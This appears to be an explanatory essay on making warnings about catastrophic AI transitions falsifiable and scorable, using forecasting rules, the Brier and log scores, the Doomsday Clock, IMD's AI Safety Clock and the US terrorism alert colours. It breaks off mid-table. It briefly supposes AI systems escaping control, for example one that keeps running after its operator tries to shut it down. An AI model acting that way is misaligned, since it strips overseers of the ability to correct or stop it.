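# Making warning indicators for catastrophic AI transitions falsifiable and scorable

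## What a warning must state before it can be checked

A warning indicator is a published signal that a dangerous event has become more likely or nearer. Weather offices, security agencies and economists issue such signals, and some people now issue them for catastrophic AI transitions. A catastrophic AI transition is a change in what AI systems can do, or in who controls them, that leads to harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and it may come suddenly. Warnings about it include clocks, alert levels, capability thresholds and dated forecasts. Many of these warnings cannot turn out wrong because their publishers name no event, deadline or probability, so readers cannot learn whether to trust the next one.

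Compare two sentences about AI:

- "We are closer to disaster."
- "Before 1 January 2029, AI agents will carry out a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion of damage." (AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps on their own.)

No outcome, not even a quiet 2029, would contradict the claim that disaster is closer, because "closer" has no unit and "disaster" has no definition. The cyberattack claim, by contrast, fails if the date passes without such an attack. The philosopher Karl Popper used this property, falsifiability, to separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). The cyberattack claim is falsifiable largely because it has a deadline. Without one, a single attack would confirm it, but no quiet period, however long, would refute it.

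Critics of AI warnings object that they can't be tested. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public positions on AI risk down into their premises, the investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that existential AI risk is such a claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI trained by present methods would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. They write that a theory with predictions about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three run an AI company and have a stake in the answer. They also count it as evidence against the theory that people rarely catch today's AI systems plotting murder,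 which implies that the theory is at least partly testable. They can still object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not state in advance which behaviour of existing systems would count against it. Reassurances can have the same defect. For example, someone who says "Developers will fix the problems as they appear" has not specified what failure would prove them wrong.

A claim can be scorable without being falsifiable. It is scorable if it gives a probability, because it can then be assigned a numerical score whether or not the event happens. If the cyberattack claim is changed to "there is a 10% chance that...", it is no longer strictly falsifiable, since neither an attack nor its absence contradicts 10%. But a long run of scores on such claims can expose a bad forecaster as surely as a failed prediction made with certainty. Scorability is more useful than falsifiability for rare events, because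 few honest people are certain whether they will happen.

Verbal phrases are no substitute for a numerical probability. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that prominent pundits offer a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* recounts a poll by the forecasting firm Good Judgment on the phrase "fair chance", which an adviser had used about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Participants took it to mean anything from 15% to 75%. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed a chart that matched such phrases to numbers. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, the intelligence agencies did not adopt the proposal at the time but have since accepted the idea.

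### The parts of a checkable warning

A warning that a stranger could check years later has eight parts. The table lists them for the cyberattack, using figures that are only illustrative.

| Part | What it settles | In the cyberattack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | AI agents carry out a single cyberattack, choosing most of the steps without human direction |
| Threshold | The value at which it counts | Direct losses of at least $10 billion, in 2026 dollars |
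| Warning window | The dated period in which it must happen | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | How likely the issuer thinks it | 10% |
| Data source | Where the facts come from | One insurer's published loss estimates, with a second insurer as fallback |
| Resolution criterion | The rule that decides yes or no | Yes if the estimate on 30 June 2029 reaches the threshold and an official investigation attributes the attack to AI agents; otherwise no |
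| Resolver | Who applies the rule | Three people without a stake, whom the issuer names at the start |
| Revision rule | What happens when the issuer's mind changes | The issuer dates each change, keeps old versions public and accepts a score for each |

Most of these parts appear in *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of the public forecasting website Metaculus. Metaculus asks authors to define their terms, cover edge cases and say what happens if a data source stops publishing. Its administrators resolve every question, and authors have no say in the resolution. It strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, because they could alter the question that earlier forecasters answered.

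Metaculus also borrows a test from Tetlock, in which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of its examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could not answer this because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another. The suggested remedy is to replace such a question with several narrower ones. Even everyday words can be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, the two sides needed an arbiter to settle what "restaurant" and "regularly sells" meant.

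The data source deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, which the contributing mathematicians did not know. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard and released a different version. A warning whose threshold is a benchmark score is exposed to such problems. Figures also change after publication, and loss estimates for a cyberattack could move by billions within a year. The resolution criterion in the table therefore fixes a data vintage, the version of the figures available on a given date.

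### Indicator, forecast and trigger

An indicator of present danger describes how things stand now. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find good ones for AI. Experts list milestones on the way to some large change, draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible, and pick out as "canaries" the milestones on which many others depend. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer this to surveys that ask experts for dates, because a date does not show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. But a canary by itself has no time window or probability, so unlike a forecast, it can't turn out right or wrong.

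A trigger is a rule for action. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if necessary. To check a trigger, one asks whether the condition was met and whether the action followed. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers work well for AI. Systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues still want concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

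Publishers often use one number as a measure of present danger, a forecast and a call to act. A clock set at some number of minutes to midnight can be read as all three. This gives someone who wants action a reason to move the hand further than the evidence supports. Stating a separate trigger for action removes that reason. If a precaution costs $200 million and would avert a $10 billion loss, for example, it pays for itself on average at any probability above 2%. A 10% forecast is then more than enough to justify acting, so there is no need to inflate it to 60%.

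### Four outcomes

Once the window closes, a yes-or-no warning has one of four outcomes. The counts in brackets come from the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing for regions of the United States in 1884, a classic case that WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* uses for teaching.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in force** | Hit (28) | False alarm (72) |
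| **No warning in force** | Miss (23) | Correct silence (2,680) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. When an event is rare, most correct forecasts are ones that it won't happen, so the share of correct forecasts is almost useless for judging the warnings. Finley's warnings did have value, because tornadoes struck on 28% of the occasions when he warned of one, compared with 1.8% of all occasions (the base rate).

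A 10% forecast cannot be entered in the table until someone sets the threshold at which a forecast counts as a warning. It would count with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 20%. Scoring the probability directly avoids having to choose a threshold.

### Two scoring formulas

The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

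The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 10% forecast scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if the event doesn't happen and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if it does. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who gave the event zero probability and then saw it happen gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

The first formula goes back to Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a US Weather Bureau paper. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so the figures here are halved to match the formula above. In his example, ten rain forecasts have an average score of 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. A simple baseline like this is called a reference forecast, and a warning that cannot beat it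 has shown no skill.

Brier also checked the calibration of rain forecasts, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more. Calibration alone is not enough. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts repeating the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they do not concentrate probability on particular outcomes.

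Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 10% has an expected score of 0.09 when announcing 10%, 0.10 when announcing zero, and 0.25 when announcing 50%. If the score were instead the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the same forecaster would do best by announcing zero, so a contest with that rule would train its entrants not to warn of unlikely disasters.

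A single outcome is still not decisive. Wharton gives the example of a journalist who called a forecast "wrong" because a court upheld a law that the forecast had given a 25% chance of surviving, although events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Likewise, a 10% warning is not refuted if the event does not occur within the forecast window. Ten such warnings would not be refuted if none of the events occurred, because ten independent events with a 10% chance each all fail to occur about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The absence of an event also barely helps to distinguish a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast, since it is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% forecast (0.99 ÷ 0.90). The event itself would be stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely under the 10% forecast.

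### Why AI transitions are hard to score

Rain is frequent enough for a weather office to score hundreds of forecasts a year. No catastrophic AI transition has occurred, so there is no base rate to serve as the obvious reference forecast. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers candidate disasters, including attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and the seizure of weapons systems, and points out that the size and spread of the losses are unknown for each. Forecasters also can't easily rely on their record on other questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on next year's test scores but poorly calibrated on when machines will match humans in general.

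Forecast dates shift by decades depending on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two could be mistaken for the same event. Rewording a single definition can shift the estimates by another ten to fifteen years.

Another difficulty is that researchers disagree about how fast AI will progress. Some expect progress to stay gradual and visible, with many lesser shocks along the way. Others think that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, inside a laboratory, before outsiders notice anything. If the second group is right, an indicator updated yearly could remain unchanged throughout the event.

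A warning can also change whether the event it predicts happens. If governments act on the cyberattack warning and no attack comes, the warning is counted in the table as a false alarm, just as a baseless one would be. Metaculus tries to avoid questions whose forecasts could do harm by bringing about or preventing the event. A forecaster can instead make the warning conditional, such as "10% if no new security rules take effect", but the warning can't be scored if the rules do take effect.

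A forecast of human extinction cannot be scored fairly, however carefully it is worded. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2040 a probability of 10% and another gives it zero. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0, and lower is better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to calculate the scores. The forecaster who said zero therefore gets the better score whenever scores can be calculated, whatever the true probability was. The Brier score is still formally proper, but nobody can apply it in the one outcome that would penalize a false zero. Forecasters can instead score a survivable event that should come earlier or that has the same causes, but they should then give readers an argument that this event bears on extinction.

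## The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists, has published it since 1947. The Bulletin moves the hand when its advisers judge that the danger has changed. In 2024 the Swiss business school IMD borrowed the design for its AI Safety Clock, on which midnight stands for the point where AI outside human control could do serious harm. Neither publisher has attached a probability or a deadline to its settings.

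### How the Bulletin sets the hand

In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the cover of the Bulletin, which was changing from a newsletter into a magazine. The clock was meant to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", as the Bulletin recounts in *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. That setting was not based on an estimate of danger, and the Bulletin has made every later setting by moving the hand from its previous position.

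Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided on each move until he died in 1973. Since then the Bulletin's Science and Security Board has decided, a board of 18 experts in fields from diplomacy to nuclear science, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The board meets twice a year, consults a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates, and announces a setting each January. Its members consider figures such as the number of warheads and the rate of sea level rise, as well as whether governments keep their agreements, but they use no formula to convert these into a time. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that the setting is a judgement on whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

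The board can decide which way to move the hand by comparing this year with earlier years, but the comparison doesn't determine whether to move it by one second or one minute. Past mistakes also carry over into later settings. If the board thinks its predecessors set the hand too close to midnight, it can correct them only by moving the hand back, which readers will take as good news about the world.

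| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The look of the cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | US and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of US–Soviet talks |
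| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change added |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Arms talks and the Copenhagen climate conference |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, made worse by information warfare |
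| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and collapsing agreements |

The table leaves out some of the smaller moves. In all, the Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 towards midnight and 8 away from it. By the end of 1991 it had made seven moves in each direction. Since then it has made twelve towards midnight and one away.

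### What midnight means, and how far off it is

On the 1947 cover, midnight meant nuclear war. The Bulletin has since widened the meaning several times. In 1980 its reasons for moving the clock included resource crises and the irrational conduct of many states. It added climate change in 2007, and by 2019 it also said that information warfare makes the other dangers worse. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) also covers the use of AI by the US, Russian and Chinese militaries, pathogens designed with AI, and "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules that might escape natural controls on their growth.

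Adding a danger can only raise the total risk, since the chance of nuclear war or climate disaster is at least as large as the chance of nuclear war alone. The 2007 change therefore warranted a move towards midnight even if nothing in the world had changed. The Bulletin moved the hand from seven minutes to five that year, and readers cannot tell how much of the move came from North Korea's bomb and how much from the new definition. A statistical office that broadens a series can publish both the old and new versions for a while so that users can separate the two effects, but the Bulletin published only one number.

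Climate change also made the clock's end point less definite. A nuclear exchange would have a date, but Bronson told a University of Chicago podcast that with climate it is much harder to have a clear sense of before and after midnight. The world could pass a tipping point and feel the effects only years later. Midnight could then pass unnoticed, and the clock has no resolution criterion for deciding whether it had.

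The Bulletin has also changed the clock's unit. It counted in whole minutes until 2017, when it moved the hand by half a minute, and it began counting in seconds in 2020. According to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026), it switched to seconds to address rapid global changes. A simpler explanation is that it was running out of minutes, since two more whole-minute moves from two minutes would have put the hand on midnight. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* attributes this to Langsdorf's drawing, which left plenty of room to move backward and very little to move forward. The article also criticizes the "faux precision" of a clock that measures nothing.

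Because midnight is a fixed end point, the moves toward it have had to shrink. The Bulletin moved the hand forward by four minutes for the first Soviet atomic test and by ten seconds for the war in Ukraine. In 2025 it moved the hand by one second, explaining that so close to the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. The move away from midnight in 1991 was 420 times as large. If one second can signal extreme danger, readers can learn only from the direction of a move, not its size. The Bulletin can also keep making ever smaller moves forward without reaching midnight.

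The Bulletin calls the Doomsday Clock a metaphor and offers no way to convert its minutes into years or into a level of danger. The clock went from 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 to 85 seconds in 2026, but this twelvefold drop does not mean the world is twelve times as dangerous. Readers still naturally take minutes as a measure of time, and UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the clock as representing how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe.

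### Decades without the event

When the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock's hand in 1949, it told Americans that they need not expect bombs within a month or a year. Its 1953 statement was much closer to a forecast. It said that after a few more swings of the pendulum, "from Moscow to Chicago, atomic explosions will strike midnight for Western civilization", but not how long a swing lasts. No nuclear war came, and in 1960 the Bulletin moved the hand back to seven minutes because relations had improved, without mentioning its 1953 statement.

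In 2015 and 2016, the Bulletin said the "probability" of global catastrophe was "very high". Nobody can score that claim because it gives no number or period. If the Bulletin meant 20% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in the twelve years from 2015 to 2026 was about 7% (0.8¹²), and the absence of one would be strong evidence against its claim. If it meant 5% a year, the chance was 54%, and the absence of a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it.

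In TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, was asked whether there is much to fear after 68 years without a catastrophe. She replied that none had occurred "because national leaders have so far heeded warnings", opened lines of communication and signed treaties. She added that the risk remains as long as the weapons exist.

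This may well be true of the 1960s and the 1980s, when leaders did those things, but it fits the recent past badly. In 2015 the Bulletin wrote that world leaders had failed to act with the necessary speed, and in 2026 it wrote that the major powers had become more aggressive "rather than heed this warning". If leaders ignored the warnings of those years, their response cannot explain why no catastrophe followed, so either the yearly risk was lower than the settings suggest or the world was lucky. Luck is a serious possibility, since in 1995 the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to launch an attack. But a forecaster who had given yearly probabilities would have had to weigh the near misses against the quiet years and publish the result. The Bulletin has never recalibrated its scale in this way.

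### The critics and the Bulletin's defence

The psychologist Steven Pinker called the clock a political stunt and pointed to its founder's stated aim, "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". The record counts against party bias, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents. Benedict defended the clock by saying that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it, but the count at the time was 8 moves away and 13 towards. The Bulletin openly uses the clock for advocacy. In its 2026 statement, it calls on Congress to repudiate President Trump's "war on renewable energy". The clock also draws more daily visitors to the Bulletin's website than any other feature. None of this makes a setting wrong, but the people who choose it also have an interest in how readers respond.

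Pinker also found the clock inconsistent. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and at five minutes in what he called the "far calmer 2007". Benedict answered that too little was known during the crisis about the circumstances or the likely outcome. Rabinowitch had earlier defended the clock more generally, saying that it reflects "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" and does not follow the ups and downs of the power struggle between states. On this view, the setting should depend on arsenals, treaties and habits of communication. After the crisis, the two governments set up a direct communications line and signed a test ban, and the Bulletin moved the clock back to twelve minutes.

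The defence is a fair answer to the complaint that the hand did not move for ten days. A board that meets twice a year cannot track a crisis, and an indicator of lasting danger does not need to. But the crisis was also evidence about the lasting danger. When a bridge nearly collapses under ordinary traffic, engineers repair it and also conclude that it was weaker than they had thought. By the same reasoning, the danger between 1960 and 1962 was greater than the Bulletin believed when it chose seven minutes. The remedies of 1963 may justify the later setting of twelve minutes, but not the earlier one, which the Bulletin has left uncorrected in its timeline.

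Outsiders also cannot easily tell which events the board counts as lasting. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board did not move the hand. Bronson said it had already factored in the rising tensions. Eleven months later, the board moved the hand forward ten seconds, largely because of the war. The war may by then have done more lasting damage than the board had expected, but readers cannot check this because the board never said how much of the war it had counted the first time.

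The Bulletin announced in 2020 that the world was more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War, and in 2026 that the hand was closer to midnight than ever before. Both claims are valid only if old and new settings are comparable. The Bulletin therefore can't easily answer Pinker's comparison by arguing that the two settings measure different things because midnight included climate change by 2007.

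Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2016 that the Doomsday Clock mixes a "grab bag of threats", which can leave people paralysed. Smaller tasks, such as preventing the accidental detonation of a warhead, are easier to take up. The Bulletin's yearly statement does name separate actions for separate dangers, but most people hear only the number, which would move by the same few seconds for a failed arms treaty as for a dangerous new microbe. Separate hands on the clock for nuclear war, climate and biology would meet much of Sandberg's objection.

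James Ball, writing in the *New Statesman*, found no objective method behind the Doomsday Clock's settings and compared the Bulletin to a secular doomsday cult. He is right about the method, but the comparison is less apt, since the Bulletin publishes its reasons and has moved the hand back eight times. Also, a clock setting can't be proved false, unlike a cult's prediction that the world will end on a given day.

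### IMD's AI Safety Clock

A team at IMD led by Professor Michael Wade launched the AI Safety Clock in September 2024 to track the risk of "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence". IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes this as AI that does well across cognitive tasks, acts without supervision in many settings and can operate in the physical world. The team assesses sophistication (how well AI systems reason and solve problems), autonomy (how far they act without people) and execution (how far they can affect the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons). It also considers regulation and AI companies' own safety policies.

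| Announced | Time to midnight | Developments IMD cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 minutes | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | Better agents, open-source models, work with the military |
| February 2025 | 24 minutes | Cheap, powerful models such as DeepSeek's, US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 minutes | GPT-5, agents in large companies, AI weapons |
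| March 2026 | 18 minutes | Agents in everyday software, robots, the Pentagon's AI strategy |

All four moves brought the clock closer to midnight. It still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026, and IMD does not appear to have announced another move since.

Unlike the Bulletin, IMD has given its scale a starting point. IMD (2024) called the three-minute move of December 2024 "a major bump", explaining that the clock runs from 11 p.m. to midnight. The first setting was therefore 31 minutes into the hour, and Wade wrote in TIME that "we are now about halfway there". The March 2026 setting is 70% of the way. The hand moved eleven minutes in the eighteen months between those settings, and at that pace it would reach midnight around August 2028. IMD does not make that forecast, and IMD (2025) calls the clock a signal of trends rather than a prediction of dates, but Wade's description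 of it as about halfway to midnight invites readers to calculate one.

IMD's own texts define midnight differently. At the launch, IMD (2024) defined it as the point when uncontrolled AI "could inflict significant harm on humanity". A year later it was the moment when such AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests, and in TIME it was the tipping point where such AI could bring about existential risks. Significant harm is far less severe than a threat to humanity's existence. Every version uses the word "could", so midnight is when a disaster becomes possible, and it might pass without one. Nobody could observe midnight directly, and if IMD declared it and nothing happened, IMD could still say that a disaster had become possible.

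Outsiders also cannot check IMD's method. Its team combines expert opinion with data from a private dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD has not published the weights it gives to the three dimensions, to regulation or to the experts, so nobody else can work out why the events of late 2024 moved the clock three minutes and those of early 2026 only two. News feeds are an awkward source for measuring danger, because coverage grows with public interest in AI even if the danger has not changed.

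IMD explains the AI Safety Clock's settings with long lists of developments, some of them remote from loss of control. The March 2026 announcement, IMD (2026), includes job cuts at the payments company Block and a UN finding that automation threatens women's jobs more than men's. These may matter a great deal, but it is hard to see how they bring uncontrolled AI nearer. The lists also don't show how much each item counted, so the same event can count twice. Wade wrote in IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) that the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill had moved the clock closer to midnight. IMD then listed the veto again among the developments for the December move.

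IMD promotes the clock in mainstream media to "maximise impact and raise awareness", and says it does not aim to cause alarm. It also sells executive courses on AI, which it advertises on the clock's page. In the September 2025 announcement, IMD's dean of executive education said that leaders "must be AI-literate". IMD benefits when managers worry about AI, just as the Bulletin gains readers from its January announcement.

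IMD's claims about what the clock can do conflict. Wade told TIME's readers that the warning was "based on hard data" and that the setting measured how close the tipping point was. But in its FAQ, IMD writes that "we do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI" and compares such predictions to betting on a lottery that may have no ticket. It also dismisses most expert forecasts there as speculative opinion and presents the clock as more rigorous. Its examples include Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years and Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Those forecasts may be poor, but Kurzweil's can be checked in 2029, while IMD's more elaborate method has produced no claim that could turn out wrong.

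### What would move the hands back

Past moves suggest what could turn the Doomsday Clock back. Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed arms-control treaties, and two followed an easing of tension between the superpowers. The eighth came in 2010, when the United States and Russia were negotiating a new treaty and the Copenhagen conference had produced what the Bulletin considered a breakthrough on climate. The 2026 statement lists steps that could reduce the danger, including renewed US–Russian talks on arsenals and talks among the United States, Russia and China on military AI, particularly in the command of nuclear weapons. It does not specify how many seconds each step would move the clock back.

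The clock's past moves are not a reliable guide either. In January 2016, six months after the nuclear deal with Iran and weeks after governments had adopted the Paris climate agreement, the hand stayed at three minutes to midnight. The Copenhagen climate talks had achieved less than Paris, yet they had helped to move the hand back. Bronson has said that the board might have moved the hand back in 2017 if Donald Trump had not won the election and taken the United States out of both agreements. But the board moved the hand forward in January 2017, months before he announced the withdrawal from Paris and more than a year before he left the Iran deal. It must have been acting partly on a forecast of what he would do, although Benedict had insisted that the clock "is not a forecasting tool" and draws on events that have already occurred.

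The AI Safety Clock's published settings include no backward moves to learn from. Yet Wade wrote in November 2024 that meaningful safeguards move the hand away from midnight and that the European Union's AI Act had "helped push the clock back". Perhaps the first setting would have been closer to midnight without the Act. When the EU began to enforce the Act, IMD mentioned the Act in the same announcement in which it moved the hand two minutes forward.

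Part of the difficulty is that the clock's three dimensions, sophistication, autonomy and execution, are unlikely to fall. Sophistication will almost never fall, because engineers will still know how to build capable models, whereas governments can dismantle warheads. Autonomy and execution could fall in principle, if companies withdrew agents or armies gave up AI weapons, but that would go against every trend IMD has recorded. Better methods of control do not visibly offset these gains. In March 2026 IMD reported that safety research had matured, but it still moved the hand forward. A clock built like this will probably advance whenever AI does, so readers can learn little from its advance about whether AI is getting harder to control. Incentives also make warnings rise more easily than they fall, and the American terrorism alerts are a better example of this.

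IMD has begun to name conditions for moving the clock again. It is watching for fully autonomous agent systems that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, for models that plan strategically over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems, and for a growing role for AI in military decisions. The condition about agents could become checkable if IMD specified a number of organisations, defined minimal oversight and set a date. However, all of these conditions would move the clock towards midnight. IMD closed the announcement by asking whether the clock would stabilise or move closer, and did not mention that it could move back.

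### A probability for each setting

To make the Doomsday Clock scorable, the Bulletin would have to choose an event, a period and a probability for every setting. Suppose the event is a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, the period is the following year, and the probability doubles whenever the time to midnight halves. The Bulletin would then need to choose the probability at only one setting, which would determine all the others. The table compares a mild version, with a probability of 1% a year at two minutes to midnight, and an alarmed version, with 10%. Both are illustrations, not the Bulletin's views.

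| Setting | Mild version, chance per year | Alarmed version, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes (1991) | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 7 minutes (1947, 1962) | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 minutes (1953) | 1% | 10% |
| 85 seconds (2026) | 1.4% | 14% |
| **Chance of no such war from 1947 to 2026** | **67%** | **2%** |

The bottom row combines the yearly chances for every setting since 1947, including those left out of the earlier table. No such war has happened, which is unsurprising under the mild version but had only about a one-in-fifty chance under the alarmed version. The record therefore favours the mild version by more than thirty to one, before counting the near misses, which favour the alarmed version. The present clock is compatible with both versions, so its readers have learned little from eight decades of history about how to interpret it. The exercise is also too generous to the clock, because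 the settings since 2007 include dangers other than nuclear war.

If the Bulletin published probabilities, it could also stop moving the clock by ever smaller numbers of seconds. Like the clock, a probability has a fixed end point, but a change from 1.4% to 1.5% has a definite meaning, and the board could revise an old figure when it learned more. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the board might have written in 1963 that its 0.3% estimate for 1962 should have been 3%.

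IMD would have to do more, because it does not define midnight as an event. It could replace "could inflict significant harm" with something an investigator can confirm, for example that an AI system kept running for a week after its operator tried to shut it down. Then 18 minutes might stand for a 4% chance of that within a year and 20 minutes for 3%. IMD could still give newspapers the minutes, as long as it printed the percentages beside them. If IMD instead means the clock to show progress toward midnight, as Wade's "halfway there" suggests, it needs to say what AI could do at 11 p.m., what it will be able to do at midnight and how to measure the distance between them.

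## The US terrorism alert colours and the incentive to raise a warning

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the risk of terrorism on a scale of five colours. Before the system ended in April 2011, officials raised the national level five times and lowered it each time, but never to either of the two lowest colours.

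| Colour | Name | National use, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | The normal level |
| Orange | High | Five alerts of 10 to 30 days |
| Red | Severe | Never (three days in 2006 for flights from Britain) |

At first the attorney general chose the level with the Homeland Security Council, a White House body of cabinet members and heads of security agencies. From 2003 the secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose it after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the level was meant to depend on how credible, corroborated, imminent and grave a threat was. But the presidential order that set up the system did not specify how strong the evidence had to be for each colour. In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen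 note that a federal plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its levels, so such criteria were possible. The order also combined probability and gravity in one rating, so orange could mean a likely car bomb or an unlikely nuclear one.

The Department of Homeland Security lists sixteen changes of alert level, eight up and eight down. From 2004 the department limited its alerts to particular sectors, first financial firms in and around New York and Washington, then mass transit, then aviation. Aviation went to orange or above in August 2006 and was still at orange when the system ended. The alert was therefore in force on Christmas Day 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. An attack during an alert would count as a hit, but this alert had been in force for more than three years and gave airline staff no reason to be more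 careful that day than on any other.

Some changes had little to do with new intelligence. In February 2003 DHS lowered the level to yellow, citing among other things the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. An unnamed official told reporters that the administration also wanted room to raise the level when war with Iraq began, because going from orange to red would have meant closing public buildings. DHS raised the level again eighteen days later. In July 2005, after the London bombings, DHS raised the level for mass transit but said it had no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. Its internal rules had required such information since 2003.

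Shapiro and Cohen found that none of the orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Arrests in London followed the alert of August 2004, but no evidence links them to the alert. No attack came during the five national alerts. The probability of five quiet alerts in a row would have been about 3% if orange had meant a 50% chance of an attack, and 59% if it had meant 10%. This calculation assumes that the alerts did not prevent any attacks, but extra police may have deterred attackers.

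### What an official stands to lose

Suppose an official has to choose between yellow and orange for the coming month. The table shows how much blame and loss of standing the official would face from each result. The figures are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

| Official's choice | Cost if an attack comes | Cost if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at yellow | 100 (a miss) | 0 |
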